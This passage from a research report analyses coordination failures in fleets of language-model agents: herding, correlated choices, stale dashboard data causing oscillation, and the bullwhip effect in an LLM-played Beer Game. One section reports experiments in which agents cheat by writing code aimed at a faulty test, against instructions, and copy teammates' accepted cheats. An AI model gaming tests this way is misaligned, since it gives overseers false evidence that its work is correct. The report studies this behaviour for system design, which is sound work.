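| Frontier agents out of 11 | Measured | Herding predicts | Sharing predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
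| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The results fit herding much better than sharing. Estimates from separate runs (ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737) predict a threshold of 0.14, and the measured advantage vanished at about 0.13. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because with so little data the prediction has a 95% range of 0.07 to 0.25.

The correlation between frontier agents was 0.22 to 0.25 in the mixed groups, close to the predicted 0.22. The secondary agents were almost uncorrelated.

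It is less clear that the frontier agents were anticipating the crowd. They chose against the crowd's lean only 54% of the time, where the herding model implies 60%. If they had shared an arbitrary rule, six of them would still have finished 0.28 points behind, because six of the 11 agents are a majority whichever side they pick. The loss at high shares therefore shows that the agents reasoned alike, without showing whether they reasoned well.

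A firm that runs a single fleet can learn more from the uniform groups than from the mixed ones. Eleven Pro agents lost 0.40 points each per round, and eleven Flash-Lite agents lost 0.26. Eleven agents choosing by coin flip would have lost 0.25. Among the Pro agents ρ was 0.16, so the variance formula gives 1 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.6 times the variance of independent agents, which matches the measured 2.59.

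The pilot used one pair of models, one prompt and one to three runs per setting. The lone frontier agent's advantage is particularly uncertain, with a standard error of 0.13.

### Private random numbers

If the problem is that agents think alike, a natural remedy is to randomise some of their choices. Suppose each frontier agent, with probability r, replaces its choice with a coin flip. Its average contribution shrinks from 2q − 1 to (1 − r)(2q − 1), so the group shifts less towards B and B can remain the quieter side.

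The value of r that keeps B the less crowded side depends on how many frontier agents there are. With ε = 0.1, q = 0.8 and half the players on the better model, the secondary agents pull the average vote towards A by 0.1 and the frontier agents pull it towards B by 0.3(1 − r), so B stays less crowded only if r is above two-thirds. With three-quarters of the players on the better model, r must exceed 0.89, and the frontier agents then hardly use the model. Fixing r at 0.5 only raises the share of players on the better model at which frontier agents start to lose, from 0.25 to 0.4. Above 0.4 they still lose, though by less.

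Chong and colleagues tested a version of this by adding a private random number between 0 and 1 to every agent's prompt, which the agent could use or ignore. The correlation between frontier agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 in groups with two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 in groups with six, but it barely changed in groups with three. The frontier agents did not clearly regain an advantage. The lone frontier agent went from 0.11 ahead to 0.04 behind, and six frontier agents still finished 0.24 behind in a single run.

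One likely reason is that the agents had no way to flip coins more often as the group became more crowded. Another is that they hardly used the number. The frontier agents' choices matched the rule of picking A whenever the number was below one half in 58% of cases, where chance alone gives 50%. This implies that about a sixth of their choices followed the number. The secondary agents mentioned the number in 88% of their explanations but matched the rule only 52% of the time. The test also changed both groups at once, so the effect on the frontier agents is hard to isolate.

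So the pilot mainly shows that a language model is a poor source of randomness, and it provides little evidence against randomness itself. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which models failed to act randomly even when prompted to, and recommends an external random number generator. Asking the model to write its own random text is no substitute, because such text contains repeated patterns that make the resulting choices biased and correlated, according to *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026).

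It works better for the model to set the probability and for ordinary software to make the draw, as Mori and Johnson also recommend. If ten agents compete for four free slots, each agent's model can set p = 0.4, and a few lines of code then send a request with that probability. Each agent needs its own seed, the starting value for its random number generator, because two agents with the same seed draw the same numbers. Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how varied its text is, has a weaker effect. Ballestero and colleagues found that even at the highest setting, copies of a model clashed more often than people did.

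Random draws still leave some overload, as the 31% baseline shows. Where agents can claim slots through a database, claims are better.

### Copying other agents

Agents that see one another's actions can avoid duplicating them, but they can also imitate one another. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), each agent's recommendation adds to a popularity signal that later agents see, so early choices can become self-reinforcing.

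The largest set of experiments on imitation concerns cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. Agents could pass it only by writing code aimed at the test itself, which the instructions forbade. They could also open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, much like the shared state of an operations fleet.

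When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated once the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented this. When an AI reviewer read the code and rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time and the others 2%. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

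The agents probably had a reason to copy their teammate's cheat, since honest code could not pass and the cheat was the only working method they could see. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) offers some support for this. Models that could reliably solve a task alone conformed to a unanimous group 10.4% of the time, well below the 32% that Solomon Asch measured in people in 1951. Each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest. Operations agents are therefore most likely to imitate one another during an unfamiliar incident, when a shared mistake may also do the most harm.

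Agents do not always imitate what they see. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A shared prompt can also produce the same behaviour without any example to copy. When told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and were not told this.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the percentages won't carry over directly to ordering stock or restarting servers. Still, they suggest that a firm should be careful about what it includes in its shared record. Other agents can learn from "agent 3 has incident 41" that they should stay away. If the entry is instead "agent 3 restarted the database and the alarm cleared", they also see an action they could copy.

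### Mixing models, and when similarity helps

Using different models is the most obvious way to lower ρ, and in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues it cut unwanted agreement from 27% to 8%. Giving copies of one model different personas reduced it less, and personas made no further difference when the models already differed.

The benefit of using several different models may shrink as models improve. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked seven models how they would trade in 64 market scenarios. They removed the part of each answer explained by the gap between price and true value, then compared the remainders. The more capable two models were, the more closely their remainders matched. Averaging over more models could reduce the variance of the remainder only from 0.021 to about 0.010, because the half that is correlated across models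 does not cancel out.

Sharing a provider made no significant difference, so Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from several companies does not address the main cause. Seven models are too few to support that conclusion, since no more than four of the 21 pairs can have shared a provider. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) did find a small difference. On a mix of test questions, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 across families.

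Pairwise correlations can also make a varied fleet look safer than it is. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), compared with the roughly 2% that pairwise correlations predicted. Seventeen is a small number, but the result suggests that some inputs make every model fail at once, a pattern that engineers of backup systems call common-cause failure.

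Variety also has drawbacks. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that a more diverse group of models gives better answers if the average quality stays the same, but that seeking diversity often brings in weaker models. Chen likewise found that combining models rarely beats the best single one. Both works concern questions with a right answer, where a weak model makes the group's results worse. When ten agents need to spread across ten servers, nearly any server will do, so a firm loses less by including weaker models. It loses more if those agents also have to diagnose the fault. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* adds that variety may make individual agents somewhat less consistent and efficient.

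Sometimes a firm wants its agents to be alike. If a network fault cuts agents off from one another and they must all switch to the same backup site, copies of one model are a good choice because they matched each other 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. Similarity also helps when the agents are right. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language-model traders. The price followed the true value more closely as the number of language-model traders grew.

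That changed when every model trader also received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. The price error then grew with the number of model traders, reaching five to seven times the error with random traders alone. Mixing models would have helped little here, because it removes only the correlation that comes from shared training. Ten different models reading the same wrong dashboard can still all order capacity at once.

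## How stale data turns correction into oscillation

A dashboard can mislead a fleet simply because it is old. Suppose ten agents each correct a tenth of the capacity gap they see, so that together they correct all of it (k = 0.1, K = 1). Let x(t) be the gap at step t, positive for a shortage and negative for a surplus. If the agents act on data that is d steps old, then

x(t+1) = x(t) − K x(t−d).

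With fresh data (d = 0), a shortage of 100 units disappears in one step. With data one step old (d = 1) and a shortage of 100 in each of the first two steps, the gap runs

100, 100, 0, −100, −100, 0, 100, 100, 0, …

The first correction is the right size. On the next step, the agents still see a shortage of 100, so they order another 100 units. Then they see a gap of zero and do nothing, although the firm now has a surplus of 100. On each of the next two steps, they see that surplus and release 100 units, which brings back the original shortage. Demand has not changed, but the firm keeps swinging between 100 units too few and 100 too many.

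Fifteen such agents have K = 1.5. With fresh data, the gap runs 100, −50, 25, −12.5, so they overshoot but settle. With data one step old, it runs 100, 100, −50, −200, −125, 175, 363, and the swings grow by about 22% a step. In practice, they would grow until they hit a limit such as zero capacity or the most the firm can spend.

A slow action has the same effect as old data. If agents see the current gap but new servers take d steps to start, each step's change still depends on the gap d steps earlier, so the equation is the same. Abe and Phung-Duc (2026), in *Load balancing in parallel infinite-server queues with action delay via phase representation*, modelled jobs that choose between two servers and then take time to arrive. They found that, near balance, this delay gave the same stability condition as a delay in the information. So d has to be the total lag between a change in the real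 gap and the effect of the response: the age of the dashboard data, the time an agent spends reasoning and the time a server takes to start.

### How much delay a fleet can tolerate

To find out when the swings die away, try a solution of the form x(t) = z^t. The equation becomes z^(d+1) − z^d + K = 0, and the gap shrinks to zero only if every solution z has a size below 1. For d = 1 and K above ¼, both solutions have size √K, so the limit is K = 1. Giladi, Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, derived the limit for any delay:

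K < 2 sin(π/(4d+2)).

Below this limit, the fleet may still overshoot a few times before it settles. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (2009) gives a stricter condition, K ≤ d^d/(d+1)^(d+1), under which a shortage shrinks without turning into a surplus. This condition also works when the delay varies, as long as it never exceeds d.

The table applies both limits to agents that each correct a tenth of the gap:

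| Delay, d | Swings die out if K is below | Largest such fleet | No overshoot if K is at most | Largest such fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 19 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 6 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 4 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 2 | 0.07 | none |
| 10 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.04 | none |

Since K = Nk, adding agents reduces the delay a fleet can tolerate. If each agent corrects 2% of the gap, ten agents remain stable with data up to seven steps old, twenty with data up to three steps old, and forty with data only one step old. A firm can therefore make a stable fleet oscillate by adding copies of an agent that works well, even if the data gets no older.

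A continuous version covers agents that act at many different moments, with K as the share of the gap that the fleet corrects per unit of time. According to *Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Staleness* (2024), the gap closes if K times the delay is below π/2, or about 1.57, and closes without oscillating if the product is below 1/e, or about 0.37. A fleet that corrects 20% of the gap per minute therefore starts to overshoot when the delay reaches just under two minutes, and no longer closes the gap when the delay reaches nearly eight.

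A short delay can help a cautious fleet close a gap faster. With K = 0.25, a shortage of 100 falls to 18 after six steps with fresh data and to 11 with data one step old. The agents with older data respond to an earlier, larger gap, so they correct more, which helps as long as they are correcting too little.

The formulas come from research on training neural networks, where several computers adjust one network and each works from a slightly old copy. Giladi and colleagues tested their formula on an image-recognition network. They trained the network until it settled, introduced a delay, and found that the largest correction that did not destabilise it shrank in inverse proportion to the delay, as the formula predicts. Language-model agents are less regular, and the same agent may correct half the gap one day and all of it the next, so a firm should keep K well below the limit.

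### Chasing the emptiest server

Delay also causes trouble when agents order the right total but must choose where to send it. Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?* studies this with an imaginary bulletin board that lists the length of the queue at every server. Jobs arrive at random, and each is assigned to a server using only the board. The board updates once every T units of time and is accurate only at that moment. One unit is the average time needed to serve a job.

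Suppose there are 100 servers running at 90% of capacity, and T = 10. About 900 jobs arrive between two updates. If ten servers looked empty at the last update and every job goes to one of those, each of them receives about 90 jobs and can finish about ten before the next update. The other 90 servers run out of work, so they look empty at the next update and the new jobs go to them. Mitzenmacher calls this *herd behaviour* and compares it to the rush when a supermarket announces that a new checkout is open. It also occurred in a real system, TranSend. Its engineers reported "rapid oscillations in queue lengths", which happened because the system updated its load data only periodically.

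Mitzenmacher compared three rules for choosing a server: pick one at random, pick two at random and join the one with the shorter listed queue ("best of two"), or join the shortest queue on the whole board. Joining the shortest queue is best when the board is always current. But even when T, the time between board updates, was small, it did worse than random choice, particularly under heavy load. Best of two did well over a wide range of conditions, and beat best of three over much of that range.

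Dahlin (1998), in *Interpreting Stale Load Information*, gives figures for one of Mitzenmacher's workloads, where T is the time between updates to the board of queue lengths. When T was below 0.1, joining the shortest of all 100 queues beat joining the shorter of two randomly chosen queues ("best of two") by more than 70%, but it quickly fell behind as updates became rarer. Best of two beat random choice up to T = 36, but at T = 100 random choice was twice as good.

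Mitzenmacher also simulated what happens when most jobs use best of two but a few "chasers" join the shortest queue on the board. Here every job sees data of exactly the same age. The table shows the average time from arrival to completion at 90% load:

| Age of data | All choose at random | All use best of two | Chasers, if 1% chase | Chasers, if 25% chase | Everyone, if 25% chase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
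| 1 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 10.9 | 8.9 |

A chaser finishes about a third sooner than everyone else when chasers are rare and the data is fairly fresh. When there are many chasers and the data is older, they take longer than they would if they ignored the board. A developer who tests a single server-picking agent sees only the favourable case.

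More recent studies find the same pattern in other settings. He, Yang and Yu (2025), in *Randomized Routing to Remote Queues*, simulated two service stations, each 100 minutes' travel from the customers. Each station serves one customer a minute on average, and together they run at 99% of capacity. If the dispatcher always picks the station with fewer customers (and station 1 in a tie), everyone who appears in the first 100 minutes goes to station 1. Once the first of them arrive there, nearly everyone goes to station 2 for the next 100 minutes. The crowding then alternates between the stations, and the average wait is nearly three times as long as with no travel time.

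Even very short delays matter if enough happens in the meantime. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PSP*, simulated data-centre networks in which switches chose paths for packets of data using queue readings 20 microseconds old. Choosing among the paths that looked least busy gave the worst results in this test, and it did worse still in larger networks. In the paper's example, a switch has 512 ports, two of which look slightly less busy than the rest, and about 500 megabytes arrive before the next reading. The switch sends roughly 250 megabytes to each of those two ports, but each can pass on only about one megabyte in that time.

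### Ways to damp the swings

The simplest remedy is to lower the gain. With data one step old, ten agents that each correct 5% of the gap instead of 10% (K = 0.5) turn a shortage of 100 units into a surplus of 25 before the level settles. At 2.5% each (K = 0.25), they do not overshoot, but a shortage of 11 units remains after six steps. An agent needs to know how many others are responding to choose the right share, so the firm has to set each agent's share, k, and reduce it whenever the fleet grows.

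Waiting is another way to lower the gain. If all ten agents act together and then pause until their data reflects the result, they can correct the whole gap at once. If half act on even steps and half on odd steps, K is 0.5 at each step and the fleet behaves like the first example above.

Best of two also works by weakening the response. With 100 servers, the one that looks emptiest gets 2% of new jobs, compared with 1% under random choice and possibly all of them under the shortest-queue rule. A dispatcher proposed by He and colleagues weakens the response further. It sends customers to each station roughly in proportion to its capacity and adds only a small extra share for the shortest queue. They prove that when the system is close to full, any extra share within a certain range keeps the imbalance negligible. The proof applies to a limiting case, and they offer rules of thumb for setting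 the share in real systems.

The rule in *PSP* can select any port but is more likely to select one that looks less busy. In the example with 512 ports, the two quieter ones receive about 1.5 megabytes each, and most of that data leaves before the next reading. In simulations with 128, 256 and 512 processors, this rule lost no packets, while the greedy rule lost some at every size. Purely random choice did almost as well when all links were equally fast, but it overloaded the slower links when link speeds differed. A fleet with unequal servers therefore needs some information about their capacity.

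Unlike these rules, Dahlin's method takes the age of the data into account. It uses each server's last reported queue, the age of the report and the job arrival rate to work out what share of new jobs each server should get for the queues to be equal by the next update. Suppose server A last showed 4 jobs and server B showed 10. Ignoring jobs that finish, if 6 new jobs arrive before the next update, all 6 should go to A. If 10 arrive, A should get 8 of them, so each job goes to A with probability 80%. If 100 arrive, A should get 53. The older the data, the closer the split is to even.

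In Dahlin's simulations, the method matched the shortest-queue rule when data was fresh, beat existing methods by up to 60% when it was moderately old, and avoided the worst failures when it was very old. The method performs badly if it is given the wrong age or arrival rate. A firm can supply the age by putting a timestamp on every figure its agents read. The arrival rate is harder to supply when the agents' own decisions create most of the arrivals.

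Agents can also update the board themselves. In a variant that Mitzenmacher tested, each job adds one to the listed queue of the server it chooses, so the board shows new jobs immediately but completed jobs only at the next update. This worked better than estimating new arrivals from their usual rate, and TranSend's engineers used essentially the same fix. In an operations fleet, the dashboard would likewise count an order as soon as an agent places it, since agents that ignore orders in transit will place them again.

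Another option is to show agents the trend as well as the level. If a queue had 40 jobs four minutes ago and was shrinking by five a minute, a reasonable guess is that it now has 20. Novitzky, Pender and colleagues (2019), in *Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information*, analysed queues that announce their length plus a weight δ times their rate of change. A well-chosen weight lets the queues stay balanced at longer delays, and can make the swings smaller where it cannot stop them. But too much weight creates oscillation in queues that would otherwise be stable. Once δ exceeds N/(λθ), the queues are unstable however short the delay, where N is the number of queues, λ is the arrival rate and θ measures how strongly customers prefer the shorter queue.

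The capacity example shows the same danger. With K = 0.5 and d = 1, the swings shrink by 29% a step. If agents also add 0.2 times the latest change they can see to the gap, the swings shrink by 35% a step, but if they add twice that change, the swings grow by 15% a step. An agent told to "watch the trend" has no fixed weight for the latest change, so ordinary software should calculate the forecast.

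Averaging past data adds to the delay that a forecast would reduce. He et al. cite research on hospitals that announced waiting times averaged over the past few hours, which may have made patients swing between emergency departments. A dashboard that averages its figures over the past hour fluctuates less but adds about half an hour to the delay.

Finally, it helps if agents use data of different ages. When Mitzenmacher gave each job data of a random age, with many recent readings and a few very old ones, all the rules that used the board did far better than when every job's data had the same fixed age, equal to the average. Jobs arriving together were now assigned using different versions of the board, so they went to different servers, and some of the versions were nearly current. Abe and Phung-Duc found a similar effect when actions were slow. Delays spread out in this way never destabilised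 the balance between two servers, but more regular delays could. A firm that refreshes every agent's data on the same schedule loses this benefit.

### Old copies in an agent's context

Even when the shared record is current, a language-model agent may rely on an old copy of it in its context. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) formally defines the race condition that results when another agent changes the record after the copy was made. A stale check also contributed to the AWS outage of October 2025.

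Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, measured how often agents rely on old copies of data. In their opening example, an agent reads that orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50, but the agent still answers that an order of 60 does not qualify. For the main test, they built 40 question-answering tasks from sets of documents. The agent first read a document containing an altered fact, and the test software restored the original text immediately after. The agent could reopen the file before answering.

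| Help given to the agent | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 40 | 15 | 24 |
| A notice that the file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A required look at the exact changes | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Automatic repair of the old copy | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models answered all 40 questions correctly when the documents never changed, so the errors in the top row came from the stale text. A plain notice fixed only some of them. Showing the exact changes worked better, but Claude Sonnet 5 then used about 1.08 million tokens, compared with 590,000 with no help. The paper's own system, Concord, records which file each passage in the context came from. When the file changes, Concord updates the passage or removes it and makes the agent read the file again. This used about 500,000 tokens, fewer than giving no help.

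Every task contained a stale fact, so the error rates do not show how often such errors occur in ordinary work. Concord could also detect changes easily, since it could monitor the one tool that edited the files. A supplier's price list or another firm's database may change without notice, and the software then has to check it at intervals, which brings back some delay.

Agents can also inherit stale conclusions from one another. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) tested small models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) that received notes from earlier work. When the notes included 32 copies of an outdated conclusion, 94% to 100% of the models' wrong actions matched that conclusion. Compared with its performance after a reset, one model did 15 percentage points worse with the outdated notes but 33 points better with neutral notes of the same length, so the length of the notes was not the cause.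 These models are much weaker than those a firm would normally put in charge of its servers, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

A shared log can reduce how much agents have to read to stay up to date. In the decentralised system of Mao and colleagues, each read returns only what has been added since that agent last looked. An agent must read the log before submitting its work and must resolve any reported failure that affects its solution. Agents still choose when to read during a task, so the required read limits how stale their information is at submission but not while they are working.

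### A limit on staleness

*Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes a limit on how stale an agent's copy of shared data may be. The design adapts a method that processors use to keep their local copies of memory consistent. Each agent keeps its own copy of a shared file, and a central service records which agents have one. When an agent changes the file, the service marks the other copies invalid, and their holders must fetch the new version before using the file again. The *bounded-staleness* rule adds that no agent may keep reasoning from an outdated copy for more than a set number of steps. Parakhin calls this number K, but this report calls it B because K already stands for the combined gain.

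The paper defines B both as a number of steps and as a number of changes to the file. This matters for the delay model because only the first definition limits how long an agent can act on old data. If B is three changes, an agent may keep an outdated copy for a few seconds or for a week, depending on how often the file changes.

Parakhin's mathematical proof is about how much data is transferred. Suppose n agents work for S steps and the file changes W times. Sending the whole file to every agent at every step takes nS copies. Fetching it only when needed saves at least 1 − (n + W)/S of that, which is 85% for four agents, 40 steps and two changes. The proof assumes that each fetch transfers the whole file and that all changes go through the central service, and it does not show that agents' data stays fresh.

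Parakhin used a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, to test three agents sharing one file with B = 3. The check covered about 2,400 states and found no case in which two agents held changed copies at once, version numbers went backwards or the staleness limit was broken. Parakhin does not claim to have verified larger fleets.

The staleness result is the weakest of the three. The published formula subtracts a version number from a count of steps, and the specification doesn't require an agent to fetch a new copy when it reaches the limit. Starting from version 1, an agent that reads its copy five times in a row has a staleness score of 5 − 1 = 4, which exceeds a limit of three. The reported result must therefore depend on settings that the paper does not give.

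The headline token savings of 84% to 95% come from a simulation without language models, in which agents acted with a fixed probability and picked files at random. Parakhin calls the gap between this simulation and real use the most significant limitation. The simulation counted tokens, so it cannot show whether agents with fresher copies made better decisions. In tests on slow cloud machines, when a model took more than 20 seconds to reply, the service's lease could expire before the agent had finished, and the service then discarded a valid change.

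Even a staleness limit that works covers only the lag between the shared record and an agent's copy. Suppose copies can be three steps old, the dashboard runs two steps behind reality, and new servers take five steps to start. The total delay can then reach ten steps, and at k = 0.1 a fleet with a constant ten-step delay is stable only if it has one agent. Cutting the limit on copies from three steps to one would still not allow a second agent. But if the dashboard counted servers that are still starting, the delay would fall to five steps, and two agents could work without causing lasting swings.

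## How partial data amplifies orders along a supply chain

Agents with up-to-date data can still order far too much if each one sees only its own part of the operation. Suppose a firm has one agent ordering stock for its shops, one for its regional warehouse, one for its national warehouse and one scheduling its factory. Only the shop agent sees what customers buy, and each of the others sees only the orders from the agent it supplies. When sales rise by 10 cases, the shop agent orders 10 to replace what it sold and another five in case sales stay high. The regional agent sees orders rise by 15, treats all 15 as demand, and adds 50%. If the other two agents do the same, the factory makes about 51 extra cases.

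Orders vary more as they pass up a supply chain, which is called the *bullwhip effect*. Each agent responds to the previous agent's response, so the excess multiplies, whereas when ten agents respond to one shortage, their corrections only add up.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, trace the name to executives at Procter & Gamble, who noticed that customers bought Pampers nappies at a fairly constant rate, while retailers' orders fluctuated a lot and wholesalers' orders even more.

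### The Beer Game

Business schools teach the effect with the Beer Game, a simulation from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they receive goods, fill the orders that have arrived and decide how much to order from the next company up. An order takes two weeks to reach the supplier, and the goods take at least two more to come back. Holding a case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and owing a case to a customer costs $1. The players all try to keep the total cost low, but they cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer sees customer demand. In the classic version, demand rises once from four cases a week to eight and stays there, which is enough to cause large swings at the factory.

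Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) traced such swings in real supply chains to four practices, each of which can make sense for the firm that follows it. Firms revise their forecasts after every change in demand, so they order for the expected rise as well as the actual one. They order in batches, which turns steady sales into one large order followed by several weeks of none. When they expect a shortage, they ask for more than they need, because suppliers often ration goods in proportion to orders. And they stock up when prices are low, then stop buying.

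In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) found that players also make the simpler mistake of not accounting for goods they have ordered but not yet received. He compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes until the first one arrives. Most players blamed customers for the swings that their own orders had caused.

Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested whether this mistake alone is enough to amplify orders. They removed the other four causes. Prices were constant, the factory had unlimited capacity, small orders cost nothing extra, and every player knew that weekly demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8. In theory, each player should then pass on the orders it receives. But in 11 teams of students, the variance of orders rose in 82% of the steps from one company to the next, and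 the average variance was about 5.4 times as high at the factory as at the retailer.

The players' orders show why. An extra case in stock reduced a player's next order by 0.24 cases on average, and an extra case on order reduced it by only 0.03. Under the best policy, either would have reduced it by a full case. All 44 players gave less weight to goods on order than to goods in stock. Logistics managers who played an informal version had the same bias.

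A player who ignored pending orders completely would in effect be acting on data four weeks old. With that delay, correcting more than 8% of the gap each week causes overshoot, and correcting more than 35% causes instability. At 24%, the player would overshoot before eventually settling, and its supplier would meanwhile react to the overshoot.

In a second experiment, Croson and Donohue showed every player the current stock of all four companies. Orders varied less, mainly at the distributor and the factory, but 42 of 44 players still undercounted what they had on order. In *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"*, Katok and Hyndman (2023) ran the game with 484 students at two universities and only partly replicated the result. Sharing stock data lowered the median variance at both, but the difference was statistically significant only at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.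 The average variance there rose from about 1,150 to 4,650 because a few players placed very large orders.

### How fast the swings grow

The bullwhip effect can occur even when no one makes a mistake. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Chen et al., 2000) derives a lower bound on the effect for a retailer that follows a sensible ordering rule without error.

The retailer forecasts demand as the average of the last p weeks. It aims to have enough stock, including goods on order, to cover L weeks of forecast demand, where L is the time from placing an order to receiving it. Each week it orders what it has just sold, plus any change in its target. When a new week enters the average and the oldest one drops out, the forecast changes by the difference between them divided by p, and the target changes by L times that. If D(t) is demand in week t, the order is

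q(t) = D(t−1) + (L/p)(D(t−1) − D(t−p−1)).

Suppose L = 3 and p = 6, and demand in the newest week is 12 cases higher than in the week that drops out of the average. The forecast rises by two cases and the target by six, so the retailer orders six more cases than it sold.

If demand in one week is independent of demand in the next, the variance of orders divided by the variance of demand is

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

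This equals 2.5 in the example. It is a lower bound because a retailer's orders will vary even more if it also adjusts its safety stock to recent variability.

If four companies in a chain all follow this rule and each forecasts from the orders it receives, the bound grows by a factor of 2.5 at each stage, reaching 2.5⁴, or about 39, at the factory. If all four see customer demand and use the same forecast, only the lead times accumulate, so L is 12 at the factory and the ratio is 1 + 24/6 + 288/36 = 13.

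| Company | Demand data shared | Not shared, lower bound | Not shared, exact value without safety stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Wholesaler | 5 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Distributor | 8.5 | 15.6 | 24 |
| Factory | 13 | 39 | 83 |

The last column comes from applying the order equation four times in a row. It is higher than the bound because, under the rule, an unusually large order tends to be followed by an unusually small one six weeks later, and the next company amplifies that pattern too. The standard deviation of the factory's orders is about nine times that of customer demand, or 3.6 times with shared data.

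Sharing data does not remove the amplification because every company still revises its stock target whenever the forecast changes. The factory receives the revisions of the three companies below it and adds its own. A company that kept its target fixed would order exactly what it sold, so it would not amplify orders.

Steadier forecasts can reduce amplification more than shared data can. If the companies average over 24 weeks instead of six, the exact ratio at the factory falls from 83 to about 3.1 without sharing, and to 2.5 with it. The drawback is added delay, as with an averaged dashboard.

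The formulas assume that average demand is constant, that suppliers always deliver on time and that companies can return surplus goods for free. Chen and colleagues report that the assumption about returns made little difference in simulations. Simchi-Levi's *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information* defines L as the lead time plus one, so L = 3 for a firm whose goods spend two full weeks in transit.

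### Language models play the Beer Game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced the four players with language-model agents. Each agent saw its own stock, backlog and incoming order, and chose how much to order. The researchers ran each set-up 30 times with identical demand and instructions.

In the best set-up, the agents' average cost over 20 weeks was 652, 80% below the student average of 3,207. This set-up used a small model (Qwen-3 4B in the paper's text, but Qwen2.5 3B in its results table), shared demand data and a spending limit.

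The student average makes the agents look better than they were, because a few bad games pull it well above the median team's cost of 1,735. It covers 11 teams, whose costs ranged from 696 to 8,785, after the researchers dropped a twelfth with a cost of 208,920. The best agents' costs were still 62% below the median. But GPT-5 mini without any help had costs 33% below the student average and 23% above the median.

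The researchers then tested possible remedies. In one test, a central component passed the current week's customer demand to every agent but made no decisions. In another, each agent's orders could not exceed a fixed budget.

| Change in average cost | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current customer demand shared | −38% | −18% | −25% | −7% |
| Budget cap | −39% | −25% | −41% | −3% |

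Extra data sometimes made results worse. When the agents also received five weeks of past demand and an analysis of its volatility, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 69%, but the newer models did worse than with current demand alone. Data on stock and goods in transit, which should help an agent count what it has already ordered, brought little benefit and often made the swings larger. A firm should therefore test whether each addition to its agents' shared data helps.

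#### Different orders in identical games

GPT-5 mini's costs over 25 weeks varied widely from run to run, averaging 3,927 but reaching 8,644 in the worst run. Long and colleagues call such variation *agent bullwhip* when it grows along the chain. The term refers to differences in the same company's order in the same week across identical games, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect refers to changes in orders from week to week within one game. The retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, but the distributor's and factory's differed widely, and more so as the game went on. This happened even when customers bought exactly four cases every week.

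In mathematical terms, the variance of an order has two parts. One comes from demand, and the other from differences in what an agent decides when demand is the same. Long and colleagues show that both grow along the chain at a similar rate. In their simplified model, each company's stock target covers θ weeks of forecast demand, and the forecast gives weight λ to the latest order. The growth factor per company is then at least

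Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ).

With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. If each of four agents adds random variation with variance σ² to its stock target, the variance of the factory's orders is at least 2σ²(1 + Γ + Γ² + Γ³), or about 56σ². The retailer's random variation accounts for 35σ² of that.

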